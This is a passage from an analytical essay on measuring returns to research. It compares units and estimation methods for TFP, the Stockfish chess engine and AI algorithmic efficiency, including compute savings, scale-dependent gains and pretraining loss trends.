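Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and α is capital's share of income. In the first equation, A is TFP. In the second, Z is the labour index mentioned earlier, which economists call *labour-augmenting* technology. Both equations describe the same economy, so A = Z^(1−α), and therefore Z = A^(1/(1−α)). If capital earns a third of income, Z = A^1.5.

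The best-known estimate for the United States, from the work of Bloom and colleagues, can be stated either way:

| | TFP (A) | Labour-augmenting technology (Z) |
|---|---|---|
| λ, by assumption | 1 | 1 |
| β | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Long-run rise in the measure when research doubles | 25% | 40% |
| Long-run rise in income per person when research doubles | 40% | 40% |

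Measuring output in Z instead of A raises the estimated returns by half, even though the underlying facts are the same. The last row doesn't change because long-run income per person is proportional to both Z and A^1.5.

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, builds this into the model from the start. Output there is A^σ times labour, where σ (sigma) is the percentage by which output rises when A rises by 1 percent. Income per person then rises with research effort to the power

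γ = λσ/β

Replacing A with A^k divides both σ and β by k and leaves γ unchanged. This makes γ the more useful estimate for anyone who wants to know how research affects incomes, since r can be used for that only after working out σ for the same unit.

The literature doesn't always distinguish labour-augmenting productivity from TFP. In the 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues, the production function defines A as labour-augmenting, but the data are the official series for multifactor productivity (TFP). Jones takes γ to be one third in an account of American growth, and notes in passing that the productivity figures there are in labour-augmenting units. In TFP units, his one third would be only 0.22, so its closeness to 0.32 doesn't confirm that estimate. Jones also assumes the one third instead of estimating it from that account, and uses it to infer that research effort grew by 3 percent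 a year, while Bloom and colleagues' series for effort grew by more than 5 percent.

A similar problem arises when people carry β from one setting to another. Jones calculates how quickly growth settles down after a disturbance. If growth starts at 2 percent a year and is heading for 1 percent, it gets halfway there in 14 years when β is 3, and in 203 years when β is 0.2. The waiting time depends on β multiplied by the long-run growth rate. Changing the unit divides β by k and multiplies the growth rate by k, so the product is unchanged, but only if both numbers use the same unit. The β of 0.2 is for chip density, which grows by 35 percent a year, not 1 percent. Jones notes that faster growth would shorten the wait. At the growth rate of chips, a disturbance of the same relative size would be half gone in about six years.

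### Why the logarithm behaves differently

Jones shows that the law of motion also describes a quality ladder that gets harder to climb. On such a ladder, ln A is proportional to the number of rungs that researchers have climbed, so it measures the total number of ideas so far, with each equal percentage improvement counted as one idea.

The trouble starts when someone puts this total back into the Jones law and calculates *its* percentage growth. Writing L for ln A, the law becomes

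dL/dt = θ e^(−βL) I^λ

(1/L)(dL/dt) = θ e^(−βL) I^λ ÷ L

The right-hand side is no longer a power of the technology measure times a power of effort, so no fixed β will fit, except in one special case discussed below. The growth rate of L also depends on an arbitrary starting point, because the logarithm is zero when A equals 1 and statisticians choose which year that is. Nobody knows how many equal percentage improvements people had already made by 1948.

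If each year A triples and research effort doubles, the returns to research are ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or 1.58, in every year. The table shows how this estimate changes if we measure the technology by ln A instead and divide growth rates as before.

| Year | r from A | r from ln A, if A starts at 1 | r from ln A, if A starts at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.44 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
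| 30 | 1.58 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

By year 10, ln A has reached 11 in the third column and is rising by 1.1 a year, which is 10 percent. In the last column it has reached about 18, so the same rise is only 6 percent. The r calculated from ln A falls towards zero whatever the starting value of A, as it would for any technology that grows exponentially. Starting A at 1,000 instead of 1 does not change the r calculated from A itself.

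### Choosing between a score, its logarithm and its exponential

When a measure X has no obvious scale, Erdil and colleagues' rule, mentioned earlier, is to use whichever of X, log X or exp X should eventually grow exponentially when research input does. In the tripling example, the version to use is A.

The rule sounds circular, and for one purpose it is. Imagine a world where research productivity really is constant, so that β is zero and λ is 1, and let research effort grow exponentially. The growth rate of A then rises along with effort, and A grows much faster than exponentially. An analyst following the rule would discard A and choose ln A, which does grow exponentially. This is the special case in which the logarithm fits. With β at zero, the equation above becomes

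(1/L)(dL/dt) = θ L^(−1) I

and this is the Jones law with a β of 1. The analyst would report that ideas are getting harder to find, in exactly the world where the hypothesis that Bloom and colleagues set out to test is true.

If effort grows exponentially, technology can grow at a steady rate only if β is positive. Anyone who picks a measure because it grows steadily has therefore assumed that β is positive. This objection does not apply to the finding by Bloom and colleagues, because TFP and transistor counts were standard measures long before anyone fitted the law to them.

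The rule doesn't determine the size of r, which still has to be estimated from the data, because exponential growth can be fast or slow. Applying the rule also takes judgment about the subject, since it depends on how the measure should eventually behave and not just on the shape of the curve so far. Without that judgment the results can be silly. If Philippon is right that American TFP has risen in a straight line since the war while research effort rose exponentially, a mechanical reading of the rule would have us use the exponential of TFP. The estimate of r would then depend on the scale chosen for TFP, and would be about 0.5 if TFP is set to 1 in 1947 and about 50 if it is set to 100.

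This example also shows a gap in the rule that seems more serious than the circularity. If A grows exponentially, so do A², the square root of A and every other power of A. We can use the rule to justify taking the exponential of a score, but not to choose between exp(X), exp(X/10) and exp(X/143), because they are all powers of one another. The choice matters because the r we get is proportional to the power we use. We need some other basis for deciding how many points of the score count as a doubling.

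### The chess engine

Erdil and colleagues found such a fact for Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, in which only differences matter. A player with a 100-point lead is expected to score about 64 percent against the weaker one, whether their ratings are 1,600 and 1,500 or 3,600 and 3,500. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction, so Elo has no natural zero, and it makes no sense to say that a program's rating grew by 3 percent.

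Developers have measured how much stronger Stockfish plays when it runs faster. Erdil and colleagues used this relationship to turn a rating gap ΔE into a saving in computation:

efficiency factor = exp(ΔE/143)

A gain of 100 Elo counts as a factor of 2.01, about the same as doubling the computing time, and a gain of 200 counts as a factor of about 4. This gives the unit a definite meaning, because equal Elo gains now correspond to equal proportional increases in computing time.

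For research input, they used the number of tests that developers ran each day on Fishtest, the platform for trying out proposed changes to the program. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of 2.4.

Dividing the growth rates can be badly misleading when growth is unsteady. In the earlier example of an additive technology, ten researchers add ten points a year. Its β is 1, so if λ is also 1, its r is 1. But the technology grows every year while the number of researchers stays constant, so the ratio of the growth rates is infinite. Using this ratio to estimate r assumes that all progress comes from growth in research effort, when some of it comes from constant effort on a young technology.

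Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted the law itself by maximum likelihood. They added random disturbances to the equation and found the values of β and λ that made the observed history most probable. They also allowed for sudden jumps, because Stockfish improved sharply in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The best fit gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. With returns that low, testing that grows by 23 percent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent, which implies that most of the 55 percent was temporary.

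The fitted value is much better than the other, though the evidence for it is not overwhelming. A model with research input predicted the last fifth of the data better than a model without it, assigning those data about 16 times the probability. Erdil and colleagues chose the split so that the 2020 jump fell in the earlier part, where both models could be fitted to it. They also warn that developers may run more tests when the program looks ripe for improvement, which could bias the result in either direction.

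All of these numbers depend on the constant 143. If a doubling of computing time added 82 Elo instead of 99, the same ratings and tests would give an r of 1. Using a single constant also assumes that a doubling adds as much Elo to a weak version of the program as to a strong one. If it adds less to the strong version, then recent Elo gains represent more doublings than the formula implies, and the true r is higher than 0.825.

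### Fitting the law to the American economy

The same method gives a less dramatic result for American TFP. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.245, compared with 0.27 from dividing the growth rates and the 0.32 implied by Bloom and colleagues' figures. The individual exponents were far less certain. The best estimates were 5.4 for β (standard error 2.5) and 1.3 for λ (standard error 0.8).

The ratio r is easier to estimate than λ and β separately, because economies with different values of λ and β can have the same steady growth. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 4 in one economy, and λ is 0.5 and β is 2 in another, r is 0.25 in both. If research effort grows by 5.2 percent a year in each, both will settle at TFP growth of 1.3 percent, and we couldn't tell them apart from data on that steady growth. They would differ only after a sudden change. If effort doubled, growth would at first double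 in the first economy and rise by 41 percent in the second.

American history offers few changes of that sort. Between 1948 and 2014, the correlation between the logarithms of TFP and research effort was 0.974, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. By a rule of thumb from Erdil and colleagues, this multiplies the effective sample size by 1 − 0.974², leaving about 3 useful observations out of 67. Measuring technology in a different unit does not help, because the correlation is the same for any power of TFP.

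Bloom and colleagues avoided the problem by setting λ to 1. Erdil and colleagues let it vary and checked the stability of their fit by repeating it on 100 resampled versions of the data. In six of these, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. The standard error of r across all 100 was 17.4, and in theory it has no finite value, because r is a fraction whose denominator can come close to zero. Once they set aside the runs with negative λ, the median r was 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056. So the data give a fairly precise estimate of r if we already believe that research effort raises TFP.

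### Does the unit matter more than the method?

Each row of the table changes the output unit but keeps the data and method the same. For the United States, the unit changes from TFP to labour-augmenting technology. For Stockfish, the change is hypothetical and counts 82 Elo, instead of 99, as a doubling.

| Case | Method | r as published | r after the change of unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bloom and colleagues, λ set to 1 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
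| United States | Ratio of growth rates | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| United States | Maximum likelihood | 0.245 | 0.37 |
| Stockfish | Ratio of growth rates | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Stockfish | Maximum likelihood | 0.825 | 1.0 |

For the American economy, changing the output unit changes r by a factor of 1.5, slightly more than the factor of 1.3 between the highest and lowest estimates in a given unit. For Stockfish, the choice of method changes r by a factor of nearly 3, far more than any plausible error in the value of a doubling would.

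What A includes can matter as much as either. Jones attributes 1.0 of the 1.3 percentage points of annual productivity growth to ideas and 0.3, which Jones calls a rough guess, to a better allocation of talent as barriers against women and Black Americans fell. Leaving the 0.3 out of A lowers the growth-rate estimate of r by nearly a quarter.

The choice of unit can also have a large effect on estimates for other kinds of software. Erdil and colleagues looked at linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, where software became about nine times as efficient between 1998 and 2018. Dividing growth rates gave an r of 1.5, while their preferred method gave 1.1. The 90 percent range for the preferred method was wide, from 0.2 to 3.1, because they had only one observation of progress.

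They point out that better algorithms often save more on large problems than on small ones, so "nine times" has to be an average over problems of some typical size. Suppose an old algorithm takes n³ steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes n². The saving is a factor of 100 when n is 100, and a factor of 10,000, the square of 100, when n is 10,000. If all progress were of this kind, two analysts who picked these two benchmark sizes would, without either making a mistake, get values of r that differed by a factor of two.

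Changing the unit moves the estimate from 0.32 to 0.48 but leaves every forecast the same, and doubling research still raises income per person by 40 percent. Changing the method moves the estimate from 0.32 to 0.245 and lowers that figure to 29 percent. In this sense, the choice of method matters more. But better data can eventually settle which method was right, while no data can settle the unit. The reported uncertainty doesn't cover the choice of unit either. The standard error for Stockfish describes how precisely the law fits given the constant of 143, and changing that constant makes the standard error grow or shrink along with r.

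The choice of output unit matters little for whether r is positive, but it matters a great deal when comparing r with a fixed number such as 1, as people do when they ask whether AI research could become self-reinforcing.

### Checking a published estimate

A reader who comes across a value of r can usually find out what it means in a few steps.

1. Work out what doubles. An r of 0.5 means that doubling research multiplies something by 1.41, and that something has to be more specific than "technology" or "software". For Stockfish, it is the computing time needed to reach a given playing strength, turned upside down.
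2. If the underlying data are scores, find out how many points the authors counted as a doubling, and why. An outside measurement, such as the effect of running a chess program faster, is a good reason. A convenient scale is not, and an r calculated from the percentage growth of the score itself is best ignored when the score has no natural zero.
3. Convert to the unit that the question calls for. Over the same period, divide the change in the logarithm of the wanted measure by the change in the logarithm of the published one. The result is k. Multiply r and its standard error by k, and divide β by k. If k comes out very different in the early years and the late years, the two measures are not powers of each other, and someone will have to fit the law again.
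4. Do the same for the input, which also has a unit. American research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year in effective researchers. If researchers' real wages rose by 1.5 percent a year, real research spending grew by 6.65 percent, and the growth-rate estimate of r falls from 0.27 to 0.21.
5. Look at how the authors got the number. A ratio of growth rates is reasonable for a mature technology whose progress and research effort have both grown steadily for decades. For a young one it will usually be too high, as it was for Stockfish.

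## Is a percentage saving in compute the right unit for progress in AI software?

Erdil and colleagues could give chess ratings a meaningful unit because Stockfish's developers had measured how much extra computing time was equivalent to one rating point. Researchers who study AI software use a similar measure, *algorithmic efficiency*, which they define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a level of performance took 1,000 units of compute last year and takes 500 this year, efficiency has doubled.

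*Effective compute* is software efficiency multiplied by the compute a developer uses. A developer with ten times as much compute as before and software three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute.

### Two ways to measure the saving

The direct method is to pick a level of performance and record how much compute successive models needed to reach it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from image recognition. By 2019, developers could match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, with 1/44 of the compute, a gain of about 1.7x a year. For language models, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

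This method needs several models of nearly equal ability whose training compute is known, and few such models exist. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives an example of what can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, a fivefold saving in a month implies a saving of 5^12 times, or about 240 million times, in a year.

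The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a *scaling law*, which relates a model's loss (how badly it predicts text) to its number of adjustable parameters, N, and the amount of training text, D. They then let each parameter and each word of text count for more every year:

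loss = a/(N e^(nt))^p + b/(D e^(dt))^q

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a, b, p, q, n and d are estimated from the data. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so better software raises effective compute at the rate n + d. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. Their main estimate is also 8 months, with a 95 percent range of about 5 to 14 months. Doubling every 8 months means growing 2.8x a year, which people usually round to 3x.

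In this method, algorithmic efficiency is a residual, like TFP. Any improvement that larger models and more text don't explain counts as better software, so the estimate depends on the equation used to relate them to performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good software on any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and Ho accepts that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

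### What a compute saving has in its favour

Compute has a true zero, unlike a chess rating or a test score, so it makes sense to say that one method needs half as much compute as another. Using compute also determines which power of efficiency to measure. It must be efficiency itself, rather than its square or square root, because doubling efficiency makes a given stock of chips go twice as far.

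Equal percentage savings also raise what a fixed budget can buy by equal percentages. Suppose a training run costs $1,000 and researchers halve its cost ten times. The first halving saves $500 and the tenth saves about $1, but each halving doubles what the same budget can buy. This matters because developers usually spend the same budget, or a larger one, on a better model rather than stop at the old level of performance. It is a better reason for counting percentages in AI software than economists have for counting them in TFP.

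The unit applies only to the cost of training, though. By one estimate, the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, but these models cost much more to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a related criticism of three well-known estimates, which put the time in which compute needs halve at 8, 6 and 7½ months. It argues that the estimates only appear to agree, since two concern training and the third concerns running a finished model.

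### The saving grows with the training run

So far we have assumed that a better technique saves the same percentage of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

They began with a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. It needed 1.44 times as much compute without the modern way of encoding word order, and 1.87 times as much with the normalization step, which keeps signals inside the network at a steady size, in its older position. An older training procedure raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.67, and an older activation function by a factor of 1.17. Changing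 the learning rate schedule changed it by less than 5 percent.

These savings did not multiply. Multiplying the separate savings from four changes made after 2017 gives a factor of 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the difference was a factor of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. A proportional unit is awkward here, because the four changes count as 1.8 doublings when measured separately and added up, but only 0.4 of a doubling when measured together.

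Next they trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time, at a range of sizes. They subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove. The rest fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. If the exponents were equal, the Transformer would save a constant percentage. Since they differ, matching a Transformer takes an amount of LSTM compute proportional to

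C^(0.093/0.067) = C^1.39

and the Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in its compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments the advantage was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one, and extrapolation puts it at about 77-fold for the training budgets of 2017.

A second gain also depends on scale. Until 2022, developers who followed the standard advice put too much of a growing compute budget into larger models and too little into training on more text. This wasted a small share of the compute in small runs but a large share in large ones. Correcting the mistake, a change known as Chinchilla scaling, was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 budgets.

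Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 for frontier developers, or 2.1x a year. For someone who trained with only 10^16 operations throughout, the gain was about 20-fold, or 1.3x a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes the 2025 version of this work with somewhat higher rates, 2.5x at the frontier and 1.5x at small scale.

The rate also depends on the baseline algorithm. If a series of modern Transformers is built to the same recipe, but each is trained with more compute than the last, their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year. The same models are always twice as efficient as a slightly simpler Transformer, so their growth rate against that baseline is zero.

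The main weakness of these results is how far they extrapolate. The experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, and fewer than 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions concern runs of about 10^22. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent either way, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so I trust that finding more than the estimates of the total gain.

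The experiments may even understate how much depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues credited *mixture-of-experts* networks, which use only some of their parts for each word, with a twofold saving in compute at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that put the saving at 7-fold for 10^22 operations and another that put it at 20-fold for 10^20. The figures are inconsistent, but in both studies the saving grows with compute.

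### When algorithms have to wait for compute

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme example to explain why this matters. The usual model sets capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, so dividing capability by T recovers A. Suppose instead that

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms then help only if there is enough compute to use them. The numbers in this table are invented.

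| Year | Compute, T | Algorithms, A | Capability | Measured efficiency (capability ÷ T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 400 | 400 | 160,000 | 400 |

In years 3 and 4, researchers double the quality of algorithms, but measured efficiency doesn't change. In year 5 they discover nothing, but compute and measured efficiency both quadruple.

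The error can become permanent. Suppose developers always had better algorithms than their compute allowed them to exploit, and compute tripled every year. Measured efficiency would then triple every year too. If research effort also tripled each year, we would calculate returns of 1 even though the research was contributing nothing.

Nobody thinks AI is quite like this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests, more hopefully, that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small ones. This is plausible, but if so, past efficiency gains are a poor guide to what the same researchers would achieve with fixed compute.

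### Different tasks and better data

The saving also depends on the task. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the practice needed halved every 5 to 18 months, or fell by a factor of 1.6 to 5.3 a year, depending on the task and the target score. In a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms across computer science, between 30 and 43 percent improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size, while many others stagnated.

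For some tasks the percentage saving is undefined, because an older method can level off below the target no matter how much compute it uses. Tadepalli makes a similar point about research itself. A measure that treats quality and quantity as interchangeable implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore uses "efficiency" only for output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, and separately tracks the share of tasks it can do.

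Much of the saving may come from better training text rather than better algorithms. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued this but saw signs that algorithmic changes had begun to matter more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, then took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations, and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and better recipes to a 3.7-fold increase.

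Multiplied together, those gains would be 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As with the Transformer components, combining the separate percentages gives a larger gain than the one measured jointly.

Their results also depend heavily on the benchmark. The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than an older collection of web pages, probably because the test questions were in ordinary English prose. A coding test might have reversed the order. Scale matters here too, but possibly in the opposite direction, since Forethought cites a study in which strict data filtering helped small training runs and hurt large ones.

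I see no reason to exclude compute savings due to better data from research output, but then research input should include the cost of producing that data. Leading AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and the usual measures of research effort include only researchers and compute.

Some savings also can't help at the frontier. In *distillation*, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger BERT's performance for about 3 percent of the compute. But developers had to train BERT first. A developer who has already trained the world's best model can't use distillation to make a better one, so this 30-fold saving isn't the same as having 30 times as much compute.

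### What each estimate implies about returns

To turn an efficiency gain into returns to research, r, we need to know how fast research input grew. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that it tripled every year, since staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Then

r = ln(yearly efficiency gain) ÷ ln 3

Most estimates cover mainly *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Post-training*, which teaches it to follow instructions and reason, is harder to include because companies publish little about how much compute it uses. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a common scale and found faster progress than earlier work had. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used the length of tasks that models can complete. The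 highest figure is Ho's own best guess for all training compute.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5x | 0.37 | Pretraining only |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | 2.5x | 0.83 | Pretraining only |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3x | 1.0 | Pretraining only |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5x | 1.14 | Whole stack, or mostly pretraining |
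| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6x | 1.63 | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | 10x | 2.1 | Whole stack |

The first two rows use the rates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and the revised totals would give r values of about 0.25 and 0.67. Sources also disagree about the fourth row, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists as 3.5x for the whole stack and Ho lists as 3x and mostly pretraining.

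The uncertainty within a row can be as large as the spread between rows. Ho's 80 percent interval runs from 2x to 50x a year, which gives an r between 0.6 and 3.6. If research input grew at the same rate, replacing 3x with 10x only about doubles r, because r depends on the logarithm of the gain. Ho, however, writes that the change should raise estimates of the returns "several-fold".

Some of the spread arises because the estimates cover different parts of the stack. If pretraining and post-training each became three times as efficient every year, and the savings multiplied, the whole stack would improve 9x a year and r would be 2. Anthropic has given 3x as an informal guess for post-training, without explaining why. But the experiments give us reason to doubt that the savings simply multiply.

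The higher values of r may also be too high. They were calculated by dividing one growth rate by another, which tends to overstate r in a field as young as AI, as it did for Stockfish. Research input may also now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had risen 100-fold in six months. If total input grew fivefold a year, a 3x efficiency gain would imply an r of 0.68 instead of 1.

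Scale is a larger problem, because r counts gains from bigger training runs as researchers' output. Forethought used earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues to separate the effects of scale and research. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, which implies an r of 1.08. If compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, which implies an r of 0.58. Nearly all of that slower progress came from the Transformer, so a period without such a discovery would have a much lower r.

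Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. That width seems about right. The interval spans 1, the level above which AI that does its own research could keep speeding up.

### Earlier estimates, and what Ho and Whitfill said about them

Epoch AI published some of the first estimates of this kind in 2024. Besides Stockfish, it covered computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. The median r was above 1 in all four fields, but none of the four results was statistically significant.

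The other three estimates, like the one for linear programming, rested on a single observation of progress, the average growth of efficiency over several years. For input, Epoch AI counted the people who wrote relevant papers. Efficiency was measured by savings in training compute for computer vision, in the amount of practice for reinforcement learning, and in running time for the other two. Epoch AI gave more weight to its estimate for Stockfish.

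Ho and Whitfill criticized this approach in 2025, including their own use of it in a new estimate for language models, which was also above 1. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, for instance, relies on connections between layers that researchers had developed for recognizing images. Counting only the staff and compute of AI companies leaves out universities, where research has probably grown more slowly. Including them would lower the growth of input and raise r. Because Ho and Whitfill had only a single average rate for output, they had to assume that software had improved steadily.

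They also tried a different calculation for OpenAI since late 2022, using logarithmic growth rates. Compute grew by 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. With compute given two thirds of the weight, research input grew by about 1.15. Efficiency grew by about 1.1, so r was just under 1. But if AI researchers multiplied while the compute for their experiments stayed fixed, only the third of the input that comes from labour would grow. The effective returns would then be about 0.32, and the same correction puts all their other central estimates below 1.

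Ho and Whitfill concluded that more statistical analysis of old data would achieve little. They called for experiments instead, such as isolating the effect of training data or giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. Patel and Han ran a small experiment of the first kind.

### Is every doubling a discovery of the same size?

Even if everyone agreed on the yearly saving, one doubling might not represent as much discovery as the next. The 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate is 11.7 doublings. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for 8.5 of them, the better balance between model size and data for 1.9, and everything else in their reconstruction for 1.4. Two changes therefore make up 88 percent of the output when it is measured in proportional units.

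Kortum's search theory allows for some very large discoveries, so we can check roughly whether the Transformer fits. If gains have a Pareto tail of steepness k, the average logarithmic gain is 1/k, and the probability of a gain by a factor of at least y is y^(−k). The five component savings that Gundlach and colleagues measured have an average logarithm of about 0.34, so k is about 2.9. At small scale the Transformer reduced the compute needed about sixfold, and a gain at least that large would occur about once in 180 discoveries. At the training budgets of 2017 the saving was 77-fold, which would occur about once in 300,000.

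These odds are only illustrative, because five well-known techniques are a small sample. But they make the same discovery either somewhat unusual or practically impossible, depending only on the size of the training run. A percentage saving in compute is therefore not a good measure of how much researchers discovered.

The timing is also wrong, because the law of motion links each year's growth in efficiency to that year's research effort. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of training runs, so part of the efficiency gain we measure for 2021 comes from research published in 2017.

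Other discoveries add little or nothing to measured savings in compute. Patel and Han argue that the main achievement of research on model design was to make very large training runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking far too long. A technique that does this may save no compute in a run that developers could already manage. FlashAttention reduces training time and energy without changing the number of operations, so it counts as no progress in algorithmic efficiency.

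## What do other measures of AI progress show?

Researchers can also measure AI software by how well a model predicts text, how it scores across many tests, or how long a task it can finish, rather than by how much compute the software saves. Each measure has its own unit and relates differently to effective compute.

### Pretraining loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The usual measure of how well it predicts is the *loss*, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and note the probability it assigns to "chocolate". We do this for every token in a body of text, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that typically gives the correct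 token a probability of 37 percent has a loss of 0.99. At 47 percent, the loss is 0.76.

Loss has a true zero, which is perfect prediction. No model can reach it, because some text is unpredictable even in principle. For example, a programmer may name a variable "total" or "sum" for no particular reason. Scaling laws therefore include a floor:

L = E + a × C^(−s)

L is the loss, C is effective compute, and a and s are constants. E is the *irreducible* loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute, so only L − E can fall.

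The table uses a floor of 0.5 and an s of 0.093, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers. The numbers are only illustrative, because the floor is invented and Gundlach and colleagues used different text.

| Effective compute | Loss | Fall in total loss | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | | |
| 10 | 0.82 | 8.6% | 19% |
| 100 | 0.76 | 7.6% | 19% |
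| 1,000 | 0.71 | 6.6% | 19% |

Each tenfold increase in effective compute cuts reducible loss by the same percentage, but cuts total loss by a smaller percentage than the last. If effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate, a chart of loss over time should therefore flatten out. An equal percentage fall in reducible loss always corresponds to the same percentage increase in effective compute, whereas each equal percentage fall in total loss requires a larger percentage increase than the one before.

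Nobody knows where the floor is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists this among the problems with using loss as a shared limit. The floor greatly affects how much compute it takes to reduce loss further. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. With s at 0.093, going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about 3 times as much effective compute if the floor is zero, and nearly 30 times as much if it is 0.5.

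### OpenAI's record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki published OpenAI's losses because he regards better prediction as the main source of progress in AI. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

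METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted a line with one bend to these data, which cover 13 models tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since given a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on the method used to fit the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

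Part of the contrast could come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same text into 5 percent fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 5 percent even though the model predicts the text equally well. That would hide some progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look larger. The blog also reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. Its author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on.

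### Is it an acceleration in every unit?

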